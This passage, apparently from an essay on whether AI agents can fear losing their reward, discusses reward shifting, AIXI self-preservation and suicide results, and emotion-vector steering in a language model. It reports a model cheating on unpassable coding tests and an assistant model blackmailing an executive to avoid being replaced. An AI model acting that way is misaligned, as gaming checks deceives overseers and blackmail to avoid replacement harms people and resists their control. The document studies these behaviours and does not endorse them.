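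Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.5 on every step forever, which is worth 5 when γ is 0.9. If an engineer subtracts 1 from every reward, the robot's future is worth −5. Under the 2015 model, the first version is hopeful and the second is afraid. But the subtraction lowers the value of every endless future by the same amount, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so both versions rank these futures in the same order and choose the same actions.

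The temporal-difference error doesn't have this problem. After the subtraction it becomes

(r − 1) + 0.9(V(s′) − 10) − (V(s) − 10) = r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s)

which is the same as before. Moerland and colleagues used the error instead of the raw reward for this reason. They also object that a state's value averages its good and bad outcomes, so it can hide a small chance of disaster. The 2018 theory likewise rejects state value as a measure of fear.

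The subtraction does matter if the future can end. Suppose ending counts as 0. A future that stops after two rewards loses only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from the subtraction, while an endless one loses 10. The first version of the robot prefers continuing, worth 5, to ending at once, but the second prefers ending at once because continuing is worth −5.

In the cable example, if a broken cable still counts as 0, subtracting 1 from every reward turns the fear of −0.405 into a hope of 0.405. The formula correctly reflects the robot's new preference, since the robot would now be better off with a broken cable. A negative reward may therefore give an agent a reason to welcome losing its channel, so such a reward doesn't show that the agent dreads the loss.

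### When an agent expects its own end

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found this effect in AIXI. Some of the programs AIXI uses to predict its observations stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.95, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.05 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, that is, of receiving no more observations and taking no more actions.

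Death in this sense is provably worth exactly as much to the agent as entering a state where every later reward is 0. Nobody has to write this 0 into the agent's program, because an observation that never arrives adds nothing to the agent's total reward.

An agent that already knows its environment can be self-preserving or suicidal depending on the range of its rewards, which its designers may have chosen for convenience. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

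This result concerns cases where the rewards stop, and losing control of the channel does not always stop them. In Ring and Orseau's model, the program that replaces the reward maximiser keeps running and receives the lowest reward, so subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the reward maximiser's preference for survival.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could act as a safeguard. An agent with such rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

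They also show how an agent can become unjustifiably confident that it is safe. Suppose an agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. It initially estimates its risk of dying at the next step as 5 per cent. If it survives ten steps, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the dangerous world to about 26 per cent and the estimated risk to about 2.6 per cent, even if the world is dangerous. Only the agent's death would correct this mistake, and the agent can never observe its own death. For AIXI, the estimated risk along the path it follows eventually falls to zero.

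AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it never jumps off a cliff, it never gets evidence that jumping is safe. Such an agent avoids the cliff but doesn't fear that it will die there, because it expects not to jump. Even an ideal planner can therefore avoid an outcome without propositional fear of it.

### Death or ignorance?

AIXI's missing probability may not represent death at all. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that it usually matches an agent's real chance of dying. It may show only that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of assigning that probability to possible futures and values each option by its worst case.

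If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst case is 0 forever, so this rule gives the same value as death. If they range from −1 to 0, the worst case is −1 forever, which is worth −10 when γ is 0.9. Continuing to earn −0.5 per step is worth −5, so the robot would rather do that than take an action after which it can predict nothing, and subtracting 1 from every reward no longer makes it suicidal.

But the worst-case rule isn't always more cautious. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can choose a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, but choosing 2 gives the interaction an even chance of ending before the reward arrives. With their discounting, always choosing 1 is worth 1. If ending counts as 0, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses 1. The worst-case rule instead assumes the lowest possible reward after the agent's predictions run out, which here is 1 per step. Always choosing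 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses 2 despite the risk of ending.

Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. Their framework also lets designers directly assign a utility to a history that ends, instead of letting the scale of the rewards determine it.

### Emotion concepts in language models

Researchers can look for signs of fear in a trained policy's internal activity, since it has no formula that shows what it fears. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity across the stories about it and subtracted the average for all emotions. This produced a vector, a pattern of activity associated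 with that emotion. Researchers can measure how active the pattern is, or "steer" the model by strengthening or weakening the pattern.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user expressed no fear, so the vector seems to have reflected the danger.

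The experiment most relevant to reward used programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. In one transcript, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, then less active once the model found a trick that passed the tests. Across seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when Sofroniew and colleagues strongly suppressed this vector and about 70 per cent of the time when they strengthened it by the same amount. Strengthening the "calm" vector reduced cheating. In one example, a model steered towards desperation cheated with no visible emotion in its writing.

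These results show that representations of emotion can influence whether a model cheats, but not that the model fears for its reward. A failed test puts both the task and the score at risk, so the experiment can't show whether the desperation was about the task or the score. The experiment also didn't include a threat to cut or alter the reward channel.

Another experiment did include a threat to the model itself. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. It chose blackmail in 22 per cent of trials without steering, and in 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector. But suppressing the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Together, these results don't fit a simple account in which more fear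 leads to more self-protection.

It is also unclear whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses similar vectors for the emotions of users, its own assistant character and people in stories. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to write, and they found no convincing sign of a persistent emotional state in the model's activity. They note that the model could instead keep track of such a state by looking back at earlier text.

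Experiments with models that process both images and text suggest that such vectors also help a model recognise emotions in others, which it could do without having emotions itself. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering with emotion vectors changed the emotion that models identified in an average of 47 per cent of images from one collection, but changed the gender they identified in only 2 per cent. Vectors derived from text had similar effects to those derived from images.

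### Would steering make a model afraid?

Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply any subjective experience. Davis's definition helps to explain the difference, because it requires a propositional fear that causes arousal and unhappiness. One dimension of the emotion vectors matches human ratings of arousal fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. This shows that the model distinguishes the concepts of panic and calm, but it doesn't show that anything in the model is aroused.

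A further problem is that steering strengthens the pattern without giving the model anything to fear. Davis discusses a similar case, suggested by experiments with adrenaline, in which someone could say "I feel afraid but there is nothing to be afraid of". He argues that this feeling doesn't make the person afraid. By the same reasoning, a model steered with the "afraid" vector wouldn't be afraid for its reward, even if it had feelings.

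Scientists also disagree about what fear is in animals. According to Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, some researchers trace it to basic circuits in the brain, while Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs it from concepts based on similar past experiences. If fear requires an inherited circuit, a language model has nothing comparable. If fear is built largely from concepts, a model with a detailed concept of fear has part of what is needed, though Barrett's theory concerns concepts suited to an animal's way of life.

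Researchers could still test for propositional fear by adapting the Tylenol experiment. They could tell a model that it has completed a task, then vary the stated chance that its score will be erased before anyone records it, from 0 to 100 per cent. This would threaten only the score, since the task is already done. If the model fears for its score, fear-related activity should rise with the risk and then fall as the loss becomes certain. If the activity is highest at 100 per cent, it probably reflects how bad the situation is rather than fear of something that might happen.
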